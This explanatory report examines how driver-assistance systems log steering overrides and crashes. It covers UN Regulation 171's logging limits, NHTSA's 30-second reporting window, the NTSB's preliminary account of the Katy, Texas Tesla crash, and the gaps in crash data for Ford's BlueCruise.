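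Each log entry needs a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. The log must survive a crash test, resist tampering and remain readable if the car loses power. When it fills up, the oldest entries are deleted first. A note in the regulation suggests that 2,500 entries would cover about six months of use.

The log records times only to the nearest second, with an allowed error of one second either way. Suppose it lists a steering override at 12:59:44 and a collision at 12:59:45. Even with a perfect clock, the real gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. A driver who took over 1.9 seconds before the crash may have had time to steer clear, but 0.1 seconds would have been too short. Investigators may be able to narrow this range by also reading the car's crash recorder.

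The log also doesn't have to include driver torque, so an entry for a steering override looks the same whether the driver grabbed the wheel or knocked it with a knee. A pull that stays below the takeover threshold may leave no entry, even though an investigator would want to know if the system missed the driver's attempt to take over.

The main text of Regulation 171 has no comparable list of events for the car to record. It relies on reports from manufacturers, who must notify the authority of serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the 5 seconds before the crash. They must also report each year how often the system switched itself off, but they don't have to report how often drivers overrode it. Those annual reports therefore can't show how many accidental overrides end harmlessly, the figure missing from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation.

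### Why a system that has switched off still counts

Suppose a driver notices a stopped lorry very late and pulls the wheel half a second before hitting it. In a car with latched disengagement, the system is then off at impact, even though it drove the car to within 15 metres of the lorry. If crash reports covered only systems that were on at impact, they would miss this crash. A carmaker could also lower its number of reported crashes by programming the system to switch off whenever a collision became unavoidable.

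US reporting rules prevent this by looking back 30 seconds. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, companies on its list must report a Level 2 crash if both of these conditions hold:

- The system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.
- The crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit, or set off an airbag.

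The company must report the crash within five days of learning of it, even if it learns from a news story or a lawsuit and hasn't verified the facts. A Federal Register notice from May 2026 gives the same window and deadline. The list of companies includes comma.ai, so the order covers openpilot as well as systems built into cars.

"Engaged" also includes failed attempts to switch the system on, such as when a driver presses the button, doesn't notice that the system stayed off, and lets go of the wheel.

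The length of the window affects which crashes count. In NHTSA's detailed analysis of Autopilot, 43 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental override happened less than 5 seconds after it. The other 12 could fall outside the UN's 5-second window if the override had switched the whole system off, though they might still fall within the 30-second window.

Reporting a crash does not establish who was at fault. The wide reporting window includes some crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 20 seconds, and investigators have to identify these afterwards.

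### Katy, where "engaged" and "overridden" were both true

Those two words can settle little, as the crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, shows. A Tesla hit a house and killed a woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't impose them. Its preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), describes a Model 3 on a residential street with a 30 mph limit that ended at a junction where the car had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit the house at more than 70 mph.

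The driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, so the crash isn't evidence about steering thresholds. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system's choice of speed but doesn't necessarily stop it from steering. Tesla's manual doesn't list the accelerator among the ways to disengage FSD.

*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police self-driving was on. According to the article's headline, a human was also steering. The NTSB's preliminary findings cover the accelerator and the speed but not who was steering, so they don't support the headline's claim.

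They also do not establish when the driver pressed the pedal, whether the driver meant to, or whether anyone or anything tried to brake or turn. The whole event may have been short. If the car was travelling at the speed limit and accelerated at 5 m/s², it would have reached 70 mph in about 3.6 seconds and 80 metres. To establish who did what in that time, investigators need steering torque, steering commands and pedal positions, recorded many times a second.

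The criminal case began before the NTSB had determined a cause. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on July 1, and the driver had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary data weakens the claim that FSD chose the speed, but it doesn't show whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal or misunderstood what FSD was still doing.

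### BlueCruise, where part of the record was missing

The Katy investigators recovered data from the car, but the data was patchy for two earlier crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers these crashes, which happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Three people died in total. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

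Neither driver took over, so the question was why they didn't respond. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to distracted drivers who relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. Ford told CNN, in a story carried by the television station KVIA, that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

The evidence from the two crashes differed, even though the cars were the same model. In San Antonio, one set of data the car sent to Ford showed changes of driving mode and hands-off alerts, but it ended about five and a half minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB. At its final speed, the car would have travelled about 11 kilometres in that time. In Philadelphia, investigators had data from the BlueCruise unit itself and camera images from the last two seconds.

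Ford's data connection also didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, which made it harder for Ford to find crashes it had to report to NHTSA. As with the Autopilot crash counts, a low number of reports may therefore reflect a poor data connection rather than safer cars. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

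It traced the wider problem to the lack of any federal requirement to record Level 2 data. Without one, information about whether a system was active, and what it or the driver did to avoid the crash, remains inconsistent and hard for police, investigators and even carmakers to obtain. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require two things in new Level 2 cars:

- a data connection that tells the manufacturer about reportable crashes
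- a record of when the system was available, when it engaged or refused to engage, what alerts it gave and what faults it had

The NTSB had asked for similar records in 2017. It closed those recommendations, judging the responses unacceptable, and gave the new recording recommendation the status "unacceptable response" on the day of issue.

The new list is a minimum. Data on the listed items would resolve many disputes about whether a system was on, but wouldn't necessarily show who was steering, because the list doesn't include driver torque or the system's steering commands. The 2017 version came closer to showing who was steering because it included the frequency and duration of control actions.
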